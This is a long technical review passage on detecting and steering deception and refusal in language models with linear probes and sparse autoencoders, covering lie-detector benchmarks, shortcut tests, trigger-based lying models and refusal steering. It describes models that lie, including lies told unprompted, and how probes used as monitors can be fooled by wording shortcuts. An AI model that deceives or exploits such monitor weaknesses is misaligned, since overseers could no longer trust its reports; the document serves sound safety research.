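One of the training sets in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) pairs true scientific statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Both classes contain the same true statements, so the label describes only the instruction. Another training set uses short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a probe that reads the model's state after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. According to Moustafa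 and colleagues, this probe separated deceptive replies from controls almost perfectly.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for shortcuts. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, the false answer followed an instruction and the true one did not. For example, when the user asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the false answer was "[11]" and the true one was "(13)".

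The AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B include those of a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid the shortcuts:

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | False answer obeys an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
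| DolusChat, with true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe: simple facts, some with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Moustafa and colleagues drew their examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The probe trained on it had the most training data of the eight, with 129,776 responses, and the worst result in the last column. It had apparently learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying, and more examples with the same correlation would not have corrected this. The new probe's training data included false answers that obey an instruction, so its 0.98 with the character's prompt is better evidence than its perfect score. Probes may well rely on other shortcuts that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' shortcut tests almost perfectly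 but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by the beliefs of the default assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther counts as lying when it says the Earth is flat. Their reason is that the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a character. Someone with a narrower definition could object that the model is only acting and discount the results with characters, but the failures on arithmetic in brackets would remain.

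A detector can also do well on average but poorly on the lies a safety team would most want to catch, which are those a model tells without being instructed to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on DolusChat with two Llama models, but nearly all the deceptive replies in the test came from an instruction to deceive. On the 4–9% of deceptive replies that the models produced without one, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.72.

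### Liars' Bench and its follow-up

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open-weight models. A statement is labelled a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. The labels are therefore about as careful as such labels get, but *Did you lie?* (2026), a later study that also verifies what its models believe, warns that some of its own labels may still be wrong.

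Some of the datasets have shortcuts of their own. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one for which Kretschmar and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt opens with a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. The trigger identifies every intended lie. (*Telling FIBS* itself reports probes that do catch sabotage and deception that a model never puts into words, so failure is not universal.)

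Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions were close to chance on most of the benchmark when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. They did worst when the model was asked whether it knew the answer to a hazardous question. The lies in these cases are mostly false denials, and a probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.12.

Al Zami and colleagues found a likely reason. In 125 of the 139 lies in Llama's part of this dataset, the model denies knowing the answer. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916, without using any activations. A probe that treated denials as honest would score about 0.08, so 0.12 is roughly the score to expect from a probe that mostly responds to wording.

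They then kept only the replies that read "I do not know the answer." word for word, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. They used these replies to test role-play directions, which they computed by subtracting the average activation of honest characters from that of deceptive ones. Adding characters who deny things they know had raised the score on the full dataset. With identical wording, however, none of the role-play directions scored above the range of 1,000 random directions on Llama. The extra characters had made the direction respond to denials, whether true or false.

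They built another direction without labelled lies. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same scripted denial after each, and subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. It may still track differences between the questions rather than lying, because a classifier given only the text could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. The direction covers only lies about what the model knows. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, none of the detectors in the study caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

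In their follow-up to Liars' Bench, Moustafa and colleagues asked whether the type of lie in the training data matters. They trained logistic probes on the benchmark's usual examples alone, with fabrications, exaggerations or omissions from DolusChat added, or with a mixture of all three. They tested each probe on four of the benchmark's datasets, with activations from a fifth and from two-thirds of the way through the model:

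| What the model lies about | Best addition, early layer | Best addition, later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Being a human or an AI, in a persuasion game | Exaggerations | Fabrications |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it must keep secret | None | None |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | Fabrications | Omissions |
| Knowing the answer to a hazardous question | Omissions | Omissions |

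The mixture was never the best choice. The researchers did no significance tests, so the exact order may not hold up, but no single type of lie appears to train a probe to detect all the others. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, nearly every probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on false denials of knowledge. A probe trained on half of that dataset and tested on the other half reached about 0.95. The activations therefore contain something that identifies these lies, or their wording, but the other probes learned a different direction from their training examples.

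Moustafa and colleagues compared probes on the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B with probes on the latents of a public SAE. Averaged over the five ordinary kinds of probe, the AUC was 0.64 for raw activations and 0.66 for latents on the persuasion game, 0.48 and 0.45 on the gender secret, 0.49 for both on the hazardous choices, and 0.40 and 0.35 on the false denials. They conclude that probes on latents perform about the same or slightly worse, except under harm pressure, where latents seem to help. The evidence for this exception is weak, because it rests on a few individual scores, and the average for latents is equal or lower in both harm-pressure datasets. Since nearly all these values are close to chance or below it, the comparison mainly shows that using SAE latents does not make up for unsuitable training data.

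### Harmfulness and refusal

Most requests that models refuse are harmful, so a latent trained on refused and answered prompts could learn to respond to the harmfulness of the request, to the refusal, or to both. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation of 450 harmless prompts from that of 450 harmful ones. The prompts are labelled by whether the request is harmful, not by whether the model refused it. The two sets of prompts also come from different sources, and a difference of this kind led Safe Transformer's supervised bit to respond to alarming vocabulary.

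There is good evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that activations at the last token of the request group by whether the request is harmful, whatever the model goes on to do, while activations at the token marking the end of the user's turn group by whether the model will refuse. A developer using the same labels could therefore get a different unit by reading the activation one token later.

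*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and found a cosine of 0.16 between them. The cosine between random directions in a few thousand dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so the two directions are nearly orthogonal, but more aligned than random directions usually are.

Harmfulness also seems to come first in training. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes for harmful requests worked about as well before as after. To measure refusal, the researchers converted each activation $h$ into scores $s(h)$ for the next token and computed

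$$R(h) = \log\sum_{r\in \mathcal{R}} e^{s_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in \mathcal{C}} e^{s_c(h)} ,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals and $\mathcal{C}$ a set typical of compliance. They then measured how much more the feed-forward blocks raise $R$ on harmful requests than on harmless ones. This difference grew in all 18 models.

In six models that reason before answering, Weng and colleagues detected a harmfulness signal throughout the reasoning, but the refusal signal stayed weak until just before the answer began. If a developer copies the label "refused" to every token of such a response, as SCAR does with its prompt labels, most of the labelled tokens will carry the harmfulness signal and hardly any refusal signal.

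The most informative cases for telling harmfulness from refusal are those where a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts already registered as dangerous at layer 20, but the model still gave a harmful answer. A latent for harmfulness would fire on these prompts, but a latent for refusal should not. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares both kinds of case for a classifier that reads a model's internal state before it replies. The median score was 0.998 when the model complied with a harmful request and 0.008 when it refused a harmless one, so the classifier mainly detects harm. But a tenth of the harmless requests that the model refused scored above 0.917, and the researchers accept that refusal contributes to the score in some cases.

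Models may represent refusal in more than one way. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that the direction for mistaken refusals of harmless requests differs from the direction for refusals of harmful ones and varies more from layer to layer. A single latent reserved for refusal might therefore learn one kind and miss the other.

A developer can check whether a feature only tracks vocabulary by testing it on prompts that look alike. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses harmful and harmless prompts matched so closely that a classifier using only surface features gets an AUC of 0.54. A probe on the model's internal state reached 0.99, which alarming words cannot explain. With forty labels, the best plan is probably to use ten on harmful requests that the model refused, ten on harmful requests that it answered, and the same for harmless requests. In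 the earlier example, this makes $q$ equal to 0.5, so the difference of means gives harmfulness no weight. Two of the four groups are less common, but a person who finds such a case can label it at a glance.

### Penalising unintended features

Balanced examples require knowing the shortcut in advance. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, use an SAE to find possible shortcuts and then train a classifier to avoid them. They first train the SAE on general text and fine-tune it on the task's own text, encouraging latents that never fire there to reconstruct what the others miss. A language model then reads the ten passages that activate each latent most and judges whether its meaning is relevant to the task. If $U$ is the set of latents with a clear but irrelevant meaning, they subtract those latents from the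 activation,

$$h' = h - \sum_{j\in U} z_j\, d_j ,$$

and train a linear classifier with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(w^\top h'),\,y\big) + \beta \sum_{j\in U} \lvert w^\top d_j\rvert .$$

The subtraction alone is not enough, because other features can carry the same information. For example, removing gender from the inputs to a classifier for job applications may still leave the name Alice, which suggests the applicant's gender. The penalty discourages weights that point along an unwanted direction, even if they do so through similar features that nobody flagged.

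A toxicity classifier for Mistral-7B, trained on one public dataset with a fine-tuned SAE and a penalty, reached an F1 score of 50.4 on ToxicChat, the collection to which SCAR's latent had transferred. The same classifier without these steps scored 41.0. Ordinary weight regularisation reached 42.7, and the best of the other methods reached 44.8. Without the SAE's fine-tuning the score was 49.5, and without the penalty it was 40.8, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain on this task. The score for predicting which replies people prefer rose from 69.0 to 72.4. On a set of 529 medical conversations it rose from 63.2 to 68.2, but the standard deviation between runs was about six points.

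This is the best evidence here that an SAE can help a classifier that does not otherwise use its latents, but the benefit depends on how well the SAE separates the shortcut from the concept. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a benchmark for this separation. A classifier learns professions from data where profession and gender are correlated, and the benchmark tests whether switching off the gender latents makes the classifier more accurate on balanced data. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) selected the latents most informative about whether a reply would be harmful, and others for the language of the prompt. The two groups pointed in similar directions in Llama and Qwen models, especially in the late layers where the safety signal was strongest, but were largely separate in Gemma. Penalising language as a shortcut could therefore weaken a safety classifier in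 some models but not in others.

Deception is also a harder case because a language model asked whether "instructions to keep a secret" is relevant to deception would reasonably say yes, so the latent would stay out of $U$. The filter works best on features that obviously have nothing to do with the task, such as the formatting of academic papers.

### Easy labels and unlabelled hard cases

When nobody can label the cases that matter, one option is to label easier ones and hope that the classifier carries over. A developer could also look for a direction in the unlabelled hard cases that behaves as truth should. Contrast-consistent search does this by adding "Yes" and then "No" to the same question and training a probe $p$ to give the two versions confident and opposite answers. Its usual loss is

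$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \big(p(h^+) + p(h^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(h^+),\,p(h^-)\big)^2 .$$

A probe can produce confident and consistent outputs by detecting many properties other than truth. For example, if a statement is either left-wing or right-wing, the probe could be detecting political leaning.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches and their combination in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The combination adds the loss on labelled easy examples to the loss on unlabelled hard ones, so its objective has the same general form as a supervised autoencoder's, with consistency in place of reconstruction. The easy task was to compare two numbers. The hard cases included solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers added a distracting feature to one randomly chosen solution to each problem.

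When the planted feature was a character who agrees with the solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when it was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense. The loss apparently grows with the feature's prominence to the model. On political statements, the methods were meant to identify factual correctness, but the answers from all of them except some ensembles of probes matched political leaning better. Combining easy labels with unlabelled data sometimes helped, but no combination was reliable.

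Training a probe on easy labels worked well in one test that resembles the search for rare lies. The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the unlabelled examples were safe. On Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained only on comparing numbers had an AUC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75. On the 8B model, the same approach had an AUC of only 0.67.

These experiments did not use autoencoders, but they are evidence against the idea that unlabelled activations will correct a shortcut in a small set of labels. An unsupervised loss favours whatever is prominent in the data, so if the shortcut is more prominent than the concept, more unlabelled data will strengthen the wrong direction.

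### What a latent's name is worth

Supporters of autoencoders argue that named latents help people see shortcuts, as they did for Bricken and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team. In the example with forty dialogues, someone who ranked the latents of an ordinary SAE would find that the top one fires on secrecy instructions in all sorts of text, and would probably notice the shortcut.

The developer names a reserved latent "deception" before training, after its label, and the latent keeps that name whatever it learns. If it learns to detect secrecy instructions, a dashboard will still show its activity as deception. The name may even do harm, because people have less reason to investigate a latent that already has a name.

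The developer can still read what activates a reserved latent in unlabelled text, as with any other latent. If another latent clearly represents secrecy and points in a similar direction, that may also be evidence that the reserved latent represents secrecy. But once the reserved latent represents secrecy, the autoencoder gains less from learning a second latent for it, so this evidence could be missing. An ordinary SAE, trained without the labels, avoids this problem, and a developer can use one to break down the direction of either a reserved latent or a linear probe.

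Counterexamples are a more direct check, and they can take only a few labels. The probe in the forty-dialogue example flags 76% of honest replies that follow a secrecy instruction, compared with 4% of the honest replies it was trained on. If the developer writes just five honest dialogues with such an instruction, the probe will flag at least three of them about 90% of the time. A probe that flagged only 4% of such replies would do so less than once in a thousand tries. Honest dialogues are also easier to produce than deceptive ones, because nobody has to establish that the model meant to deceive. The developer does first have to think of secrecy as a possible shortcut, which reading the latents of an ordinary SAE can help with.

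## Whether a separated feature can also change behaviour

A developer with a latent that detects deception may also want to turn that latent down to get honest answers. Good detection does not guarantee that this will work, because each latent has two sets of weights. Its row of the encoder matrix determines the latent's value from the activation. Its column of the decoder matrix is the direction in which changing the latent moves the activation. Steering uses the column, but a classifier loss directly trains only the row. A linear probe has only a row, so a supervised autoencoder might offer a means of control that a probe lacks.

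### Reading a concept and writing it

Suppose an activation has two entries. A concept adds $c$ to the first entry, and something unrelated, such as the formality of the text, adds $n$ to both:

$$h = (c+n,\; n).$$

The direction $(1,-1)$ detects the concept perfectly, because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels $n$. But adding $(1,-1)$ to the activation raises $c$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1, so the text also becomes less formal. The direction $(1,0)$ is a worse detector, because its output also depends on formality, but adding it changes only the concept.

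The same thing happens with more dimensions. If both classes have covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear detector is $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, while the shift that turns an average negative example into an average positive one is $\mu_1-\mu_0$. Multiplying by the covariance converts one into the other:

$$\Sigma w = \mu_1-\mu_0 .$$

Someone with a good probe and enough unlabelled activations can therefore work out a writing direction.

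The reconstruction loss finds a writing direction in another way. Suppose the reserved latent is 1 when it detects the concept and 0 otherwise, and is uncorrelated with all the other latents. The column that minimises the squared error is then

$$d_0=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_0,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_0)}=\mathbb{E}[h\mid z_0=1]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid z_0=0].$$

If detection is perfect, a supervised autoencoder steers with the difference between the class means, which anyone can compute without training an autoencoder.

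The column may still be useful when labels are few, because it averages over all the training text, labelled or not. In the earlier example, with 1,024 dimensions, class means six standard deviations apart and ten labelled examples per class, the difference of the labelled means has a cosine of only 0.39 with the true direction. A developer could use that difference as a probe on a very large amount of unlabelled text, then subtract the average activation of the texts it doesn't flag from the average of those it does. This raises the cosine to 0.99 if half the texts contain the concept and to 0.55 if 1% do. At 0.1% the cosine is 0.41, hardly better than before, because nearly everything the probe flags is a false alarm. A higher threshold would help somewhat. Deception is presumably rare in ordinary text, so the developer would need unlabelled text in which models deceive fairly often. The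 calculation uses only a probe and some averages, so even this benefit does not require an autoencoder.

The assumption that the reserved latent is uncorrelated with the others matters a good deal. If a free latent fires on exactly the same texts, the reconstruction depends only on the sum of the two latents' columns. The free latent's column can then carry the whole concept and the reserved latent's column none of it, even though the reserved latent is still a perfect detector.

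### AlignSAE and its swap test

Yang and colleagues designed AlignSAE with control in mind. They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people and then froze it. Each person has six facts: date of birth, city of birth, university, major, employer and city of work. AlignSAE reads the activation at the last token of a question about one of these facts. It reserves one latent for each kind of fact, or relation, and leaves 10,000 latents free.

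Training starts with 100 passes without labels, so that the autoencoder first learns to reconstruct the activations. Another 500 passes then use the full loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{bind}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{decor}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} .$$

The binding loss is a cross-entropy that makes the correct reserved latent larger than the other five. The decorrelation loss adds up the squared covariances between reserved and free latents, which discourages the free latents from carrying the same information. For the answer-prediction loss, a small network predicts the first token of the answer from the value of the correct reserved latent, which is a single number. This encourages the "university" latent to take different values for different universities. All three losses train the encoder, while the decoder columns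 still learn only from reconstruction, as in SCAR.

To test control, Yang and colleagues ask about one relation and add the column of another relation's latent to the activation:

$$h' = h+\alpha\, d_j .$$

The swap succeeds only if the model correctly answers the other question about the same person instead of the one it was asked. In one case the question was about a date of birth, and adding the "university" column with $\alpha=2$ changed the answer to "Wesleyan University". The test is demanding because the column is the same for everyone, so it can't contain the name of a particular person's university and the model still has to retrieve that itself.

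The method worked best in the middle of the network. At layer 6, the correct reserved latent was the largest for every training question and for 91.2% of questions in phrasings not used to train AlignSAE. Swaps at that layer succeeded 84.7% of the time at a strength of 2. At layer 0, the correct latent was the largest for only 23.8% of training questions, and swaps succeeded 4.0% of the time. The strength also needs tuning, since swaps at layer 6 succeeded 54% of the time at a strength of 1 and 23% at a strength of 10.

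Yang and colleagues also give a success rate of 94.8% for swaps on this task, in an abstract and in the appendices, but it can't be derived from any of their tables. The lower figure of 84.7% is better supported because it matches their count of 154 failures in about 1,000 swaps at strength 2. In 116 of those failures, the model at least gave the right kind of answer, such as a wrong university when the swap was to "university". Counting these as successes would give about 96%, so a more lenient definition doesn't produce 94.8% either.

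Several aspects of the experiment make success easier than it would be for deception. The program that generated the biographies also supplied the labels. There are 12,000 labelled questions (six about each of 1,000 people, each in two phrasings), and the test questions concern the same people. The model must also represent the relation to answer at all, and each question asks about exactly one relation.

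The evidence on the side effects of steering is weak. A language model rated the fluency of free-form text at 2.0 out of 5 before steering and 2.1 after, but only five of the texts were unsteered. The steered model was also trained to recite biographies, so it had little general ability that steering could damage. In the published examples, steering mainly changed how the text began, whereas reducing deception would require changing a whole reply. For example, when the "birth date" latent was increased, the model opened with a date and then wrote an ordinary biography.

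Yang and colleagues also trained a version with 91 reserved latents on relations from a public knowledge base. Binding accuracy was 95.6% on familiar phrasings and 75.7% on unfamiliar data, compared with 1.1% for guessing. The two relations that bound noticeably worse had examples for only four and six entities, while most had 90. However, a relation with eight entities did not bind noticeably worse. This is a small piece of evidence about how scarce labels affect binding, but not control.

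### When reading and writing come apart

Yang and colleagues retrained AlignSAE without some of its parts, and the results show that a latent can be good at identifying a concept but bad at changing the model's behaviour. Without the decorrelation loss, the latents still identified the relation with a binding accuracy of 0.689, far above the one in six expected by chance, but the swap success rate fell to 0.046. This would be expected if the free latents' columns had come to represent most of the concept.

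Without the answer-prediction loss, the opposite happened. Binding accuracy was 0.172, about chance, but swaps at a strength of 100 succeeded 72.0% of the time. This is strange because the binding loss was still training the latents as detectors. A single latent may have nearly always been the largest, while each latent still rose a little for its own relation. That would ruin the comparison between latents but leave the columns usable. A developer who had checked only detection would have discarded directions that worked for swaps.

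Skipping the unsupervised stage worsened reconstruction and sparsity and made the free latents much more redundant, with a measure of their covariance rising from 4.76 to 157.80. But binding on held-out questions was 0.970 without this stage and 0.954 with it. Yang and colleagues justify the stage partly by the risk of unstable binding, and this comparison gives no sign of that. With thousands of labels, the encoder could evidently find the relations without unlabelled training, but the experiment does not show whether it could with fifty.

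In a harder task, the model must follow two relations in a row, such as the friend of someone's manager, naming the intermediate person and then the final one. Yang and colleagues used 20 relations, 60 people and 100,000 free latents. AlignSAE's reserved latents identified the relation at each step with 100% accuracy, but the best swap success rate was 7.86%, at a strength of about 50. The rate for an ordinary SAE was between about 1.5% and 2.7%. A random choice among 60 people would be right 1.7% of the time, so the ordinary SAE gave almost no control over the answer, and AlignSAE gave only a little.

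This task includes the comparison with a linear probe that matters most here. The probe classified the relations almost perfectly. To steer with it, the researchers subtracted the weights for the original relation and added those for the new one:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,w_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,w_{\text{new}} .$$

This produced fewer successful swaps than the reserved latents did, which supports the claim that a detector's weights make a poor writing direction. But it is a weak argument for the autoencoder, because Yang and colleagues did not include the difference between the class means as a baseline, and nobody would choose the detector's weights over that difference.

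They attribute the low success rate to the edit changing only one token's activation in one layer, while the model works out the final name from information spread over all the earlier tokens. The prompts may be another cause. Each one states the two facts needed to answer the original question, but after the relation is swapped, the answer depends on a different fact, which the prompt probably doesn't contain.

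### Steering against toxicity and private information

G-SAE is a better test of ordinary steering, because it uses Llama-3-8B and concepts that people care about. To steer with the latent for concept $i$, Härle and colleagues add its column to the activation, scaled to the activation's own length:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,\gamma_i\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,d_i .$$

For toxicity they used $\alpha=-0.4$, which adds a vector 40% as long as the activation. When they steer several concepts at once, $\gamma_i$ depends on the latent's current value, so the encoder determines how strongly the decoder column is applied. To reduce a concept, they set $\gamma_i$ to the latent's value, so no steering is applied for that concept when it is absent.

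In the steering comparison described earlier, G-SAE beat the difference vector by only 0.01 on toxicity but by 0.11 on private information, with far more labels. The ordinary SAE scored 0.95 on toxicity, below both, and 0.47 on private information, between the two. Härle and colleagues credit the adjustable $\gamma_i$ for G-SAE's advantage on toxicity, but they also say $\gamma_i$ is fixed at 1 when there is only one concept, so it can't be the reason.

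The gain on private information is larger, but the score makes it hard to interpret. The score is the average of the reduction in privacy violations and a language rating. The reduction is zero by definition for the unsteered model, so that model's score of 0.41 implies a language rating of 0.82. If steering left that rating unchanged, G-SAE removed about 24% of the violations and the difference vector removed about 2%. Härle and colleagues used a strength of $-3$ for G-SAE here, well outside the range of $-1$ to 1 that they describe as practical.

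The side effects of steering vary between models. On Llama-3-8B, steering cut toxicity by 91% and lowered the grammar and spelling score by 1.1%. On the 70-billion-parameter version, it cut toxicity by 86% and lowered that score by 12%. A steering strength that is safe for one model may be too much for another, and finding the right strength requires test prompts.

Concept-bottleneck SAEs gave a similar result in vision-language models. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that most latents of ordinary SAEs in these models are hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both, and that the concept-bottleneck version improved steerability by 14.5% and interpretability by 32.1%. This suggests that labels help when the unsupervised dictionary lacks a usable latent, but it is weak evidence about language models with few labels.

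### Simple baselines and a known circuit

SAEs have done poorly in broader comparisons. In the original AxBench tests in 2025, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, prompting steered the models better than every other existing method, and fine-tuning came second. The difference of class means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. SAEs were not competitive at either task, although later work narrowed the gap in steering by choosing latents better.

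AxBench also introduced a weakly supervised method that fits a single direction for each concept, without a decoder that must reconstruct the activations. The method was competitive at both detection and steering, which suggests that a concept does not need an autoencoder to have one direction that people can inspect and use for control. However, the SAEs that AxBench compared were trained without labels, so its results do not apply directly to a reserved latent.

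Prompting also has a weakness for safety work, because a deceptive model may not follow an instruction to be honest. Steering could still be useful in that case, even if it is worse than prompting at making a model talk about a topic such as baseball.

A task whose mechanism is already understood allows a more exact comparison. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the circuit of attention heads responsible. The correct completion depends on a few attributes (the two names and their order), and a program that writes the sentences can label all of them.

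Makelov and colleagues used these labels to build a supervised feature dictionary, with one vector for each value of each attribute. It approximates an activation as

$$h\approx\bar h+\sum_i u_{i,a_i},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation and $u_{i,a_i}$ is the vector for the value $a_i$ of attribute $i$. In the simplest version, that vector is the average activation of the sentences with this value, minus $\bar h$. To change a name, the researchers subtract the vector for the old name and add the vector for the new one. These dictionaries approximated the activations well and gave good control over the model, which made them a standard against which to measure SAEs.

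SAEs trained on the task's own sentences or on web text learned interpretable features for the task, but they controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. One reason was that a slightly larger feature could hide a smaller one that mattered to the output. This is discouraging for deception, which probably accounts for little of the variance. The result favours using labels to find the writing direction, and the method that succeeded at this again used averages. The sentences were synthetic and the labels unlimited, so the experiment measures the dictionaries' best performance, not how many labels they need.

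Controlling behaviour through a feature is much easier when the layers after the code are trained to use it. In Fraser and Wielopolski's colour autoencoder, the code was the only route to the output, so removing the "red" axis was bound to affect how the decoder reproduced red. Safe Transformer trained the language model to respond to its supervised bit, and the bit then controlled refusal almost completely. SCAR, G-SAE and AlignSAE freeze the language model while training the autoencoder, so the model's later layers don't learn to use a reserved latent and respond to its direction only as they did before. Freezing the model keeps its other abilities intact until someone steers it.

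### What stronger refusal costs

Refusal is the easiest safety behaviour to test with steering, because the reply shows whether the steering worked. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. The model resisted more jailbreaks, including those that build up over several turns. But its scores on general benchmarks fell, even on harmless questions with no apparent connection to refusal.

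These latents came from an SAE trained without labels, so a reserved latent might do less damage. A cleaner column should help if the damage comes from unrelated concepts mixed into the direction, but not if the push towards refusal itself interferes with answering or the added vector is too long for the later layers to handle. Mixing is a real concern for a difference vector computed from few labels. In the simple model with equal spread and ten examples per class, steering by the full difference moves the activation along each unrelated direction by almost half a standard deviation. With a hundred examples per class, the shift is about 0.14 standard deviations.

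Much of the loss in performance comes from steering on every prompt, and a developer can avoid that by steering only when a detector fires. Suppose stronger refusal lowers accuracy on harmless questions by ten percentage points whenever it is on. If the detector falsely flags 1% of those questions, the average loss is only 0.1 points. The defence then depends on the detector, because a jailbreak that avoids detection also avoids the steering. G-SAE's adjustable $\gamma_i$ is a gradual version of this idea, in which one latent has both a reading direction for detection and a writing direction for steering. A developer could do the same with two separate vectors, using a linear probe to detect and a difference vector to steer.

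None of these experiments shows that turning down a reserved latent makes a model more honest. A swap test could be adapted to check this. The MASK benchmark already records what a model answers without pressure to lie. A researcher could apply the pressure, turn the latent down and count how often the original answer returns. Repeating the test with random vectors of equal length would show how often any disturbance of that size restores the original answer. Scoring requires comparing two answers, so it uses none of the scarce deception labels.
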